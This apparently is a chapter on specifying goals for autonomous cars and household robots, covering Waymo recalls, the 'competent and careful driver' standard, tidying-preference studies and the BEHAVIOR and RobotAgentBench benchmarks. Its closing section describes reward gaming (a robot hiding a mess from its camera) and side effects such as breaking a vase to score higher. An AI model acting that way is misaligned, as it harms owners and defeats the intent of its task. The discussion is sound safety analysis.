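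A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not change the crash record. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer announces the recall and, in the same statement, says that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The cars can have that safety record and still need the recall, because crash statistics measure harm that has happened, while the school-bus law is meant to stop drivers from risking it.

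The recall did not end the problem, but a later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car's system sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The rule would have kept the car in place if the answer had been right, so on this account the failure was a human error of recognition. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

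### The competent and careful driver

In both cases, people judged the cars by asking what a good driver would have done. One of the reports on the Cruise crash says an alert and attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. People can make that judgement even if nobody has written a rule for a pedestrian trapped under a car.

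Regulators use the same comparison for situations their specific rules don't cover. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, reproduced by Lexploria, lists minimum following distances, such as 6.7 metres at 20 km/h and 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. For conditions outside its specific paragraphs, the regulation requires the car to perform at least at the level of a "competent and careful human driver".

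Regulators now generally judge automated driving by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the central principle of the draft UN rules is that an automated driving system must not pose an unreasonable safety risk and must drive at least as well as a competent and careful person. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules in June 2026, with support from major markets including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same wording, calling for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

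This standard appeals to regulators because it supplies the missing weights. A competent driver already balances a passenger's hurry against a cyclist's safety, and knows roughly when to cross a solid line to get around a fallen branch, so a regulator can require the same balance without writing it down. "Competent and careful" is also a higher standard than average driving, since the average includes drunk drivers and the drivers who passed the bus in Austin.

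But a manufacturer cannot train a car on that phrase. Someone still has to decide what the careful driver would do in a given case, and how to show that the car does at least as well. In May 2026 the UK proposed explanatory text for the paragraph of the UN regulation that contains the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal as saying that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences, and that they may use different approaches, such as a reference driver or one based on behaviour. A related draft under the same title adds that no single approach is presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different models of a careful driver.

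The rest of the UN framework makes up for some of this vagueness. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the requirements, and must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after approval. This assumes that people will have to correct the specification once the vehicles are in use. Waymo found its first known school-bus event through its own field monitoring, after the software was on the road.

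### Driving on the same five questions

Most people agree on a short list of outcomes that matter in driving, although the pharmacy example shows that others can sometimes matter too. They differ on how much of one outcome to give up for another, and the right trade-off may vary with the region and the passenger.

Sensors can measure a car's position and speed and detect most collisions. They are worse at detecting a passenger's fear, and the software in one Cruise car did not register that the car had run over someone.

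Traffic law provides an agreed external standard, but parts of it require judgement. California requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise "all due care" and to slow down or take other action as necessary. Before the San Francisco crash, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this a potential violation of the law. A company that wants its cars to comply has to decide what speed counts as "due care".

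Apart from the address, the goal of driving changes little between trips, so a company can spread the cost of writing a careful specification over millions of them. It still has to revise the specification for places with different laws and driving habits.

A company can choose which streets and weather its cars drive in and keep remote staff on call, but it can't control what other people on those streets do. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" while discussing whether their software could have been expected to keep track of a pedestrian in such a collision.

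## What does "clean the house" leave unsaid?

A driverless car given an address can at least check whether it has arrived. "Clean the house" doesn't tell a robot how to check whether it has finished. The person who says it usually has a fair idea of the result they want but has put almost none of it into words.

### One untidy living room

Suppose a parent tells a household robot to "clean the house" and leaves for work. In the living room, it finds a half-full mug on the coffee table, a shop receipt, a child's unfinished brick model on the rug, a phone under a cushion, and a cat asleep on a heap of laundry. Assume the robot recognises everything and can pick up anything without dropping it, so any mistakes come from the goal it was given.

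A coffee mug may belong in the dishwasher, in the cupboard after a wash by hand, or where it is, if its owner has only gone to answer the door. A quick rinse removes the coffee but leaves a brown ring. Some people would call that mug clean, while others would scrub it. The instruction also doesn't specify whether the robot may use bleach.

The robot can't tell whether a receipt is rubbish just by reading it. A receipt for a sandwich is worthless, but one for shoes that turned out too small is worth the price of the shoes until the shop's return period ends.

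A child's brick model sitting among loose bricks can look much like the rest of the mess. A robot that swept everything into the toy box would tidy the room but undo an afternoon's work. The parent may want the rug clear by dinner, while the child may want nobody to touch the model. The parent gave the instruction, but the toys belong to the child, so the instruction doesn't settle whose wish counts.

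A robot will find a phone under a cushion only if it lifts the cushion, which it should do before it washes the cover. It could then leave the phone on the table or plug it in, or it could put it back in case a parent hid it from a child who has homework to do.

The laundry on the floor may be dirty, or it may have come out of the dryer an hour ago. The robot could wake the cat sleeping on it, lift the cat off, or work elsewhere and come back later. If the cat sleeps until evening, the robot has to decide whether its job is finished while the laundry is still on the floor. Even without a cat, the robot has no obvious point at which to stop. The parent would probably welcome a dusted shelf but not a reorganised desk drawer.

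### Five kinds of gap

These missing details differ in what it would take to supply them.

| Kind of gap | In the living room | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Many acceptable end states | The mug could go in the dishwasher or, once washed, in the cupboard | Nothing, if the robot picks any one of them |
| Preferences that differ between people | One person scrubs off the brown ring, another ignores it | Information about this person |
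| Limits nobody mentions | The cat must not go into the washing machine with the laundry | Someone, or something, that thinks of the limit beforehand |
| Conflicts between household members | The parent wants a clear rug, the child wants the model left alone | A decision about whose wish counts |
| Outcomes no sensor measures | The parent can still find the receipt next week | A proxy, or a person's judgement |

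Having several acceptable end states isn't a problem in itself, but it makes chores harder for researchers to write as formal conditions. A robot that washed the mug by hand would fail a condition that mentions only the dishwasher.

Unmentioned limits are more dangerous because the parent doesn't notice they are missing. Parents don't normally warn a human helper to keep the cat out of the washing machine, so most wouldn't think to warn a robot. Such damage is a typical side effect of an incomplete goal.

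More information about each person won't remove conflicts between what they want. A robot could know exactly what a parent and a child want and still need a rule for choosing between their wishes.

### Where 372 people would put things

*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people agree on one of these questions, where things belong. The researchers recruited 372 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's furniture and surfaces into places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it might lie in an untidy one, and places where nobody would expect it. The researchers collected ten answers for every pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room.

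A place counted as correct if at least six of the ten people judged it correct. For roughly three in ten kinds of object, 20 or more of the 128 combinations of room and furniture met that standard.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two participants agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two participants agree 60% of the time and would agree 40% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, researchers call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate".

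About 90% of the Housekeep data showed only fair to moderate agreement, even though the researchers had kept just the eight answers out of ten that agreed best. People agreed more about where to keep tools, stationery and sports equipment than about where to keep fruit, medicines and packaged food. For instance, some keep packaged food in a cabinet, and others keep it on the counter or in the refrigerator.

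Kant and colleagues reasonably conclude that their data capture preferences shared by a majority, but the minority is large. They simulated a robot that was given every majority preference and the position of every object. It put all the objects in places that counted as correct, yet on average only about 65% of the participants accepted each placement. The minimum possible was 60%, because a placement counted as correct only if at least six out of ten participants accepted it.

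Suppose a robot moves four objects, and a randomly chosen person has a 65% chance of accepting each placement. If opinions about different objects were independent, that person would accept all four only about 18% of the time (0.65⁴). The true figure is probably higher, because someone who agrees with the majority about one object may well agree about others.

Some of the disagreement may also come from participants who clicked through the task without much thought. The study compared strangers, so it doesn't show how often people who live together disagree. Participants were also told to assume that utensils were clean, fruit was fresh and packages were unopened, which simplified the question and ruled out the half-full mug.

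In another of the simulations, the robot did worse when it didn't know where things belonged than when it lacked a map of the house. It picked up objects by pointing at them, so clumsiness didn't affect the results. When it knew exactly where most people wanted things but had to explore the house, it placed 64% of objects correctly and tidied the whole house in 35% of attempts. When it had a perfect map but only a language model's guesses about where things belonged, it placed 44% correctly and tidied the whole house in 4% of attempts. That language model was tiny by current standards, so the gap may be smaller now.

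### Learning one person's rules

Because the majority's taste isn't good enough, researchers have tried to predict what a particular person would do. A 2015 system by Abdo and colleagues used collaborative filtering, which is also used to recommend films to someone based on what people with similar tastes liked. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns used a neural network to learn a set of numbers describing each person's tidying habits. Their study covered 12 objects and 75 people. Both approaches require collecting choices from many people first.

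*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) avoids that by asking one person for a few examples and having a large language model work out the rule behind them. In one illustration, yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The model summarises this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, so it sends a pair of black socks to the closet. Without the examples, the same model puts all the socks in the drawer and all the shirts in the closet, which is sensible but wrong for this person.

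The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five places to put things and two example objects for each place. The scores below are for objects that were not among the examples.

| What the language model had to go on | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The person's examples | 78.5% |
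| The examples, summarised by the model as a rule | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a human | 97.5% |

A few examples doubled the accuracy. But the researchers built the scenarios around recognisable sorting rules, such as separating winter clothes from summer clothes. Real households may be less consistent, and a family that keeps scissors in three rooms may have no rule for a robot to learn.

Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare TidyBot's placements with those of the best alternative. Participants preferred TidyBot's 46.9% of the time and the alternative's 19.1% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. They were judging how well the placements matched preferences written on the screen, so the study doesn't show how they would have felt about a robot sorting their own clothes.

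On a real robot with a wheeled base and one arm, the method put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly, taking 15 to 20 seconds for each. The overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects. Of those, the robot recognised the right category for 95.5% and moved 96.2% successfully. Given the person's rule and an object's category, the language model chose a suitable place every time. The three percentages multiply to 85%, so errors in locating, recognising and moving objects account for all of the failures in this small test.

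TidyBot could also infer from examples which methods a person allows, such as that it should put shirts down gently but may toss socks. The researchers settled most of the other questions themselves. They treated everything on the floor as out of place, told the robot where each container stood, and had it stop when it could find nothing more on the floor. In the living room described earlier, a robot with these settings would probably dismantle the brick model and then stop with the mug still on the table.

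Later work also learns from the individual. Han and colleagues' *LLM-Personalize* (2025) trains a language model to follow human preferences when it plans for housekeeping robots. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Hyk and Saisubramanian have a language model question the person and write down the answers as rules. The model later changes the rules only if doing so doesn't make its past decisions less accurate.

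In an adapted version of Housekeep, only one of several plausible places for an object matched the person's preference. The new method chose that place 47.8% of the time, TidyBot's method 35.5%, and a model with no information about the person 28.0%. These are averages over four language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the new method's results varied widely between models.

The drop from 91.2% to 35.5% for TidyBot's method probably reflects a harder test, in which ten examples had to cover a wide range of objects and places. The preferences in that test were also artificial, because the researchers wrote one profile for the benchmark and another language model played the person who held it. The results therefore show how well a method recovers a known set of preferences, but not how well it would do with a real family.

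### A robot vacuum has a measurable goal

Robot vacuums already clean homes without anyone having to specify what "clean" means. IEC/ASTM's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2020), an international test standard, describes how to measure their performance. Testers spread dust over a marked area of hard floor or carpet, send the robot across it in a straight line, and weigh what it collects. Other tests cover larger debris and fibres, for which testers rate the carpet from 1 to 5 against reference pictures.

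The test measures how much dust the robot collects, the same proxy that Russell and Norvig's dirt-dumping robot exploited. It works in this test because the testers put down the dust themselves and the robot cannot add more.

The standard also controls the surroundings almost as thoroughly as a factory does. The air in the cleaning tests must be between 21°C and 25°C, with a relative humidity between 45% and 55%. A separate test measures how much of a furnished room the robot covers, and the standard describes that room down to the clock, the mirror and the curtains.

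Even this list is incomplete. The 2020 edition leaves out dust in corners and along edges, dust that the robot blows back into the air, and whether the robot avoids falling down stairs. It also sets no minimum for how much dust a robot must remove. The consolidated edition, IEC/ASTM's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2022), still includes methods of measurement but no performance requirements. According to the European Commission, the EU's ecodesign rules for vacuum cleaners don't cover robot vacuums, so they don't set a minimum either.

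A clear measure makes poor performance easy to see. The European consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC (2024) cite tests by the British group Which? in which some robot vacuums picked up just 4% of the dust from carpets, which is a failure whatever the owner's preferences.

The goal can be this simple partly because people do the rest of the job. Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build* points out that owners have to clear cables and small furniture off the floor before the vacuum runs. They also have to decide what to do with the receipt and the brick model, so the robot never has to.

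### The open request causes the difficulty

Engineers tend to explain the difficulty of housework differently. The Ohio State article, by the roboticist Ayonga Hereid, emphasises soft and irregular objects, clutter, and moving people and pets. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* makes similar points about a demonstration in which the company's humanoid robot scoops toy blocks into a bin, tosses a pillow onto a couch and turns off the television. Figure describes how the robot moves, but not who decided that nobody was still using the blocks or watching the television.

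These physical problems affect how well a robot can carry out the work, but "clean the house" is hard to specify because the request is so open. "Put the pillow on the couch" is easy to specify even in the most chaotic living room, however hard it is to do. An open request would also be hard to specify in a workplace. If a manager told a robot to "tidy up the workshop", it would have to work out whether a half-built fixture was scrap and whether somebody was saving the offcuts.

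People do tend to make open-ended requests at home, however. A factory has engineers to write instructions, and it uses them thousands of times. A parent leaving the house has only a few seconds to give instructions, and a full list might take longer to write than the cleaning would take.

### Why a human cleaner manages

People give human cleaners the same vague instruction and usually get a clean house, which might suggest that the instruction is good enough.

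The instruction "clean the house" is good enough for a person who already knows most of what it leaves out. A cleaner who has never met the family knows to pick up the laundry but not the cat, and knows that a half-built model matters to someone. When cleaners are unsure about an object, they sensibly leave it where it is or put it in a neat pile on the table, because a pile is easy to undo and a discarded receipt may be impossible to recover.

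But shared knowledge doesn't cover everything a particular household wants. The perfect tidier in Housekeep knew the majority's view about every object, and on average about a third of people still rejected each placement. A new cleaner is unlikely to do better on the first visit. The cleaner asks where the baking trays go, the family mentions afterwards that the good knives shouldn't go in the dishwasher, and by the fourth or fifth visit there is less to ask. Economists call this kind of agreement an incomplete contract, and it works because both sides keep filling in what it leaves out.

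A robot could in principle do the same. It would need to know the common limits in advance and judge when to ask, since a robot that asked about every item would be no help. But if the parent wants the rug clear and the child wants the model left alone, a cleaner can follow the parent or work around the model, but can't satisfy both. Language models face similar conflicts between values in tests, and a robot that relies on a language model will sometimes have to take a side.

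### How the home compares with the factory and the road

The list of outcomes that matter in a home is long and open-ended. Just five objects in one room raised questions about property, hygiene, money and a cat's comfort, and the next room would raise others.

A camera can detect that the floor is clear, and a scale can weigh dust. But a clear floor is a proxy for a tidy room, and no sensor can detect whether the parent will be able to find the receipt or whether the child will mind what happened to the model.

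A tidy house has no outside standard like a factory's drawing or a country's traffic law. The vacuum standard covers dust and debris on floors and sets no pass mark. A majority vote could serve as a substitute, but the Housekeep results suggest it would often be wrong for the people who live in the house.

The goal also changes from home to home and from day to day. The brick model is unfinished on Friday and may be ready for the toy box on Sunday. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that a person's preferences stay stable while the robot is in use. That may be reasonable for where shirts go, but not for a model somebody is still building. A company can therefore reuse much less of its work than it could with a welding station or a set of traffic rules.

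A family can close the study door, or keep a tray for things the robot must never touch. But putting everything important on the tray is itself tidying, and the more of it the family does, the less they need the robot. They can also make a narrower request, such as "load the dishwasher and clear the floor, except for the bricks". This leaves the robot far less to guess than "clean the house", but the family has to give it some thought before leaving for work.

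## Can household chores be written as conditions a computer can check?

An engineer can turn a narrow request such as "load the dishwasher" into goal conditions that a computer can check. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford University, does this for 1,000 household activities and is probably the most thorough attempt so far.

The first BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), a competition based on the benchmark, focuses on everyday tasks that people most want robots to help with, according to its announcement. These include cooking, laundry, wiping surfaces and hanging things up. Robots attempt them in a simulator with about 10,000 objects and 50 scenes, including kitchens, living rooms and offices. Starting from what people want should keep researchers from picking only the chores that are easy to define, although the simulator must still be able to represent each one.

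### How BDDL describes a chore

The definitions use a formal language called BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language). Each has initial conditions, which describe the scene before the robot starts, and goal conditions, which describe the scene that counts as success. For the activity "assembling gift baskets", the organisers give the example "all candles must end up inside the baskets". The simulator tracks where every object is, so a program can check whether each candle is in a basket.

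Even this short goal needs careful wording. The English sentence would still be true if all the candles were in one basket and the others had none. A formal goal can rule this out by requiring a candle in each basket, but only if its author notices the problem.

To check whether a floor is clean, a program needs a definition of dirt. The simulator can cover a surface with particles that represent dust, stains or paint, which a robot can remove, and the program can check the floor for these particles. Whether the brown ring in a coffee mug counts as dirt depends on whether the activity's author put stain particles there, not on the owner's opinion.

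A goal can also list several acceptable ways to finish, as long as the author thinks of them.

### One tidying task, line by line

A checkable goal can leave out a lot, as this complete example shows. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of simulated household tasks, describes in English what counts as finishing each task. Its task "tidy the sofa area" starts with a book, a wallet and a cap on the sofa. The robot must put the book on the coffee table, store the wallet in the table's drawer, close the drawer and hang the cap on the coat rack.

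In the style of BDDL, this goal becomes four conditions, all of which must hold at the end.

| Condition | Meaning | A result that would pass but annoy the owner |
|---|---|---|
| on(book, coffee table) | The book is on the permitted part of the table | The book is closed, and the reader has lost their place |
| inside(wallet, drawer) | The wallet is in the drawer | The wallet is wet, because the robot dropped it in a glass of water on the way |
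| closed(drawer) | The drawer is shut | The drawer has creased a photograph that was sticking out of it |
| hanging(cap, coat rack) | A hook supports the cap | The cap is on a hook that its owner, a small child, can't reach |

None of the four conditions covers the sofa itself, which could still be covered in crumbs. A robot could also break a lamp and still meet all four. Adding a condition for the lamp wouldn't protect the other things in the room that a robot might break, and penalties for side effects have their own problems.

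The conditions are also stricter than some owners would be. Someone who usually leaves their cap on a shelf by the front door would be happy to find it there, but a robot that put it there would fail because the cap has to hang from a hook.

### Full success and partial credit

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an attempt is a full success only if every goal condition holds at the end. Most attempts fall short of that, so the organisers also calculate a Q-score, which gives partial credit. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) describes it as the fraction of sub-goals completed, using whichever acceptable way of finishing the robot came closest to. In symbols,

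Q = max over c of (conditions met in c ÷ conditions in c)

where each c is one acceptable way of finishing. Suppose the mug may be in the dishwasher, or clean and in the cupboard. A robot that washes it and leaves it in the sink has met none of the conditions for the first option and half of those for the second, so Q is 0.5. The organisers average the scores over several attempts at each task, with objects in different starting positions, and then over all the tasks.

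In the sofa task, a robot that did everything except close the drawer would score 0.75. Unless the scoring ignored conditions that were already true, a robot that never moved would score 0.25, because the drawer started closed.

The Q-score counts each condition equally, though the wallet's owner would probably care more about having it safely in the drawer than about having the cap on its hook. Equal weighting is still a choice somebody made, like the choice of weights in a driving reward.

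The same Q-score can also describe very different performances. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists one system's results on 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, with ten attempts at each. The system scored 0.700 both for cooking a frozen pie and for tidying a bathroom. It cooked the pie in seven attempts, so the other three must have scored zero. It fully tidied the bathroom in only two attempts, and the other eight met about 60% of the conditions on average. A partly tidied bathroom may be worth something to its owner, but the owner would still have had to finish the job after eight of the ten attempts.

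In 2025, the order of the teams depended on the measure. On the public test cases, the eventual winner had the highest Q-score, 0.26, but only the fourth-highest rate of full success, 11.2%. The runner-up had a Q-score of 0.18 and fully completed 14.4% of its attempts.

### From 12% to 41% in a year

The 2025 challenge covered 50 of the 1,000 activities. The simulator could check every goal precisely, but the winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, fully succeeded in only 12.4% of attempts on test cases that the teams had not seen. Its Q-score was 26.0%.

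Results improved quickly. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed team in 2026 achieved full success in 41.2% of attempts and a Q-score of 61.5% on the hidden tests. The two scores imply that the team's unsuccessful attempts met about 35% of the conditions on average, compared with about 16% for the 2025 winner.

The two years aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 challenge had 100 tasks, more scenes and a time limit of 1.5 times the average human time, down from twice. The human operators, who controlled the simulated robot remotely, took about six minutes per task on average. The 2025 winners, who entered again and finished ninth, provide a closer comparison. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that their learned policy's Q-score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371.

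These robots learned to clean from human demonstrations rather than from the goal conditions. The organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each task, nearly 2,000 hours in all, and the teams trained their policies to imitate them. Larchenko and colleagues' policy receives a learned code that identifies which of the 100 tasks to perform, rather than the instruction itself. It could therefore improve at "tidying bathroom" without gaining any ability to interpret a new request for a tidy bathroom.

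Larchenko and colleagues also tried a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 14 tasks where their policy was weak. The model controlled the robot through software tools after a practice session. Its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. The comparison is biased toward the model because the team picked the tasks on which it had done better than the policy in their own trials.

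A separate system built on GPT-6 Astra fully completed 37% of the 100 tasks, according to He and colleagues, though its developers ran the evaluation themselves and tried each task only once. Preparing for and attempting a task took, on average, more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes).

### When somebody writes down what the household wants

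BEHAVIOR gives the robot a known task, but RobotAgentBench also includes four open-ended requests: prepare dinner, host guests, prepare to leave and tidy the room. Mao and colleagues don't list what the robot should do for these requests, but they give it a written "household memory" that describes people's preferences, routines and storage places. For example, if the robot hears that Alex is visiting, it can read that Alex usually has Sprite and Oreos. It then has to find them on the shelf and serve them on a tray.

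For "tidy the room", the memory specifies where belongings go and how to sort the rubbish. The robot has to compare this with what it sees and decide what to move. It should also leave objects that are already in the right place undisturbed, a requirement that a simple list of moves would leave out.

The scoring only partly enforces this limit. Mao and colleagues add up the robot's progress on each required subtask, and a robot can lose credit for knocking over something it has already put away. But they describe no deduction for disturbing an object that started in the right place and was not part of any subtask. A robot could apparently knock a correctly placed vase off its shelf and keep its full score, even though the written task requires it to leave the vase alone.

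Even with the memory, robots did poorly. The best system combined GPT-6 Astra with a learned policy and made 15.4% of the possible progress on the open-ended requests. No learned policy exceeded 2% on its own. The highest score for tidying the room was 20.7%, from a system that had refined its own control tools through repeated practice.

Some results suggest that the robots had less trouble understanding requests than carrying them out. In a separate test, the robot only had to touch the object that matched a written description, such as a cola without sugar. A system based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon chose correctly 80% of the time, yet it made only 9.8% of the possible progress on the open-ended requests. The researchers also found that the planners often gave sensible instructions but then got stuck retrying one movement.

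But robots were not good at discovering what needed doing either. When they had to explore the home and touch every object that needed attention, the best system touched only 37% of them. The test also required robots to drive around and reach things, so they may have missed objects because they didn't recognize what needed attention or because they couldn't get to it.

The memory also makes the test easier than working in most homes. In one waste-sorting task, it lists clean glass containers, metal cookie tins, dry cardboard and newspapers as recyclable. A real family may never have written its rules down, and its members may disagree about them. If the memory didn't mention a shop receipt, the robot would have to guess whether to keep the receipt, just as it would without the memory.

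Tests in real homes add the problem of deciding what counts as success. No simulator tracks every object in a real home, so a person or a camera-based system has to judge the result. Figure's robots, using the company's Helix 2.5 control system, completed 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, but that score depends on the standard for judging them as well as on the robots. It is also hard to compare with the 41% from BEHAVIOR, which used different tasks, a different robot and different checks.

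### Who could write the conditions?

Researchers wrote the task definitions in both benchmarks or oversaw their design, and a robot's owner is unlikely to learn BDDL. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise can specify a task with a simpler interface. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course.

Fifteen of the participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to write a goal and a reward function that would each produce the same behaviour. To write a goal, they looked at a list of six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and chose the ones that should be true at the end. To write a reward function, they filled in a grid with the points the robot would earn for taking a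 certain action while a certain fact was true.

Participants got 8 of the 45 goals right, compared with 21 of the 45 reward functions, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. Participants saw the robot pick up the suitcase and added "the robot is holding the suitcase" to the goal, although the robot put the suitcase down before the video ended. No robot could achieve such a goal, because it would have to hold the suitcase and put it down at the same time. A reward function can give points for both steps, so thinking about the task as a sequence did less harm there.

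Clearer videos removed most of the difference. In a version with only five people, the researchers highlighted the moments when facts stopped being true, and 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward functions were correct. In another version, 15 people gave points for facts alone instead of combinations of facts and actions, and two thirds of the goals and two thirds of the reward functions were correct.

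The participants still preferred goals. In the main study, they took about 80% longer to write a reward function than a goal and reported a higher workload (12.7 against 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20). About 87% said goals were easier to specify.

The other 15 participants read a finished specification and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. This suggests that people may be better at checking a goal than at writing one, so a robot could propose its own goal and ask the owner to approve it. But picking one of three videos is easier than noticing that a proposed goal leaves something out, such as the cat in the living room.

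Rani and colleagues also found that participants added unnecessary details more often than they left out necessary ones. That would be encouraging for household robots if it held in a real home, but the study design makes it hard to tell. Participants had seen exactly the behaviour they were supposed to specify, and the interface listed every fact they could use. A parent who says "clean the house" has to think of the relevant facts without such a list. The researchers call the findings preliminary and warn that they may not apply to more complex settings.

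A goal also can't specify a route, however good the interface, because it describes only an end state. A robot looking for the shortest way to put soup on the table may carry it across a pale carpet, even if the owner would rather it went round. Rani and colleagues prove that a reward function can allow a route that no goal would produce. Their proof uses a reward of zero for everything, which makes all routes equally good, so the robot may take the longer route but gains nothing by doing so. A designer who wanted to protect the carpet could subtract points for crossing it.

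A language model could translate a spoken request into conditions, so the owner wouldn't have to write the notation. Rani and colleagues point out that the request may not contain enough information for this. The model would then have to get the missing information from somewhere else.

### Is the robot or the written goal the bigger problem?

BEHAVIOR shows that researchers can write many chores as conditions a computer can check, including chores involving stains, liquids and food. It also gives good evidence that ability is the main limit on robots today. The second-placed robot in 2026 failed 59% of its attempts even though each task had a fixed goal and plenty of demonstrations, and a better description of the owner's wishes would not have helped it pick up objects it had dropped.

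But the benchmark can't show whether the goals themselves are right. Its score measures how well the final scene matches the designer's conditions. Nobody asks a resident whether they like the result, so the score doesn't estimate how likely a family is to be satisfied. Using the designer's conditions is still reasonable for a competition, since researchers need to give every robot the same goal to compare them.

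A rough calculation shows how improving the conditions could come to matter more than improving the robot. Suppose a robot meets the written conditions in 41% of attempts, and owners are happy with 65% of the results that meet them (about how often people accepted the perfect tidier's placements in Housekeep) and none of the results that don't. The robot then satisfies owners in about 27% of attempts. Making the conditions match what each owner wants would raise this to 41%, while a robot that always met the existing conditions would raise it to 65%. Once the robot meets the conditions in 95% of attempts, it satisfies owners in about 62%. Making the robot perfect would then add only three percentage points, while making the conditions perfect would add 33.

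## What goes wrong when a robot pursues an incomplete goal?

A robot that tidied the sofa area could break a lamp on the way and still meet every condition in its written goal. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster. They argue that an objective focused on one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. A robot optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

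The vase-breaking robot cleans the office and breaks the vase as a side effect. This differs from gaming a reward, where a robot might cover a mess so that its camera can't see it instead of cleaning it up.

### Four seconds for a vase

Suppose the robot earns 100 points for finishing a job and loses 1 point per second. On the shortest path, it takes 10 seconds and breaks a vase. On a second path, it takes 12 seconds and knocks a laptop off a desk. On a third, it takes 14 seconds and damages nothing.

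| Path | Return with no penalty | Return with a 50-point penalty for vases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, breaks the vase | 90 | 40 |
| 12 seconds, breaks the laptop | 88 | 88 |
| 14 seconds, breaks nothing | 86 | 86 |

With no penalty, the robot breaks the vase, because that path scores 90 and the safe path scores 86. It would do the same if the safe path took only a tenth of a second longer, because the reward gives the vase no value. Once the designer penalises broken vases, the highest-scoring path is the one that breaks the laptop. The designer can penalise broken laptops too, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify every possible disruption.

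Besides forgetting outcomes, people may leave them off the list because they wrongly believe the robot can't cause them, according to *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024). For example, they may not realize that the robot can jump onto a table. A designer who pictured the robot walking around the vase would have written a good reward for the robot they imagined.

Sometimes no reward will both look right to a person and produce the outcome they want. In one example, a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up which switch leads to which state. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the robot to the unsafe state.

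### Why the omitted things get worse

The vase happened to stand in the way, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete goal is bound to cause harm. Its model describes the world by L attributes. A person's utility U rises with every attribute, but so does a cost C, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot's goal rises with J of these attributes and leaves out the rest.

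They first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed one, so it would not yet have settled.

A small example shows how an incomplete goal can affect the owner. Suppose a robot has 10 units of time and care to divide between cleaning the floor (F) and protecting belongings (B). The owner's satisfaction is √F + √B, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The robot's score counts only F.

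| Floor (F) | Belongings (B) | Robot's score | Owner's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

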